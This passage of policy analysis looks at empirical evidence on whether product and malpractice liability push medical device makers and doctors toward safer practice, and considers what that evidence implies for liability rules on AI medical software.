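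Studies of medical devices are more rigorous, but their results are mixed. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that US state laws limiting health care providers' liability were associated with fewer medical device patents. One explanation is that doctors who fear malpractice claims want safer equipment. If so, suing the radiologist can put some pressure on the developer. That pressure may be weaker for AI tools, because the hospital usually chooses the software.

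In another study, Galasso and Luo examined a surge in liability risk for companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. Patenting of new implants fell sharply, although the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly. A general-purpose AI developer might likewise refuse to let medical companies build on its model. That would prevent some AI errors but also keep some useful tools from being built.

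Their study of CT scanners shows the kind of improvement that supporters of liability hope for. After widely reported accidents in 2009, in which scanners gave patients too much radiation, the number of patents and new products for reducing the dose rose. The researchers attributed this to buyers' greater awareness of the risk. The study is therefore evidence that companies respond to pressure over safety, but not that the pressure has to come from lawsuits.

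The evidence on medical care is less encouraging. In 2020 Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of malpractice liability and the quality of care, and most found no association. AI developers might respond more strongly to liability than doctors do, since one change to a model can prevent the same error in thousands of hospitals. The EU's new liability rules could test this, but developers often sell the same software in Europe and elsewhere, so it would be hard to find an unaffected group for comparison.
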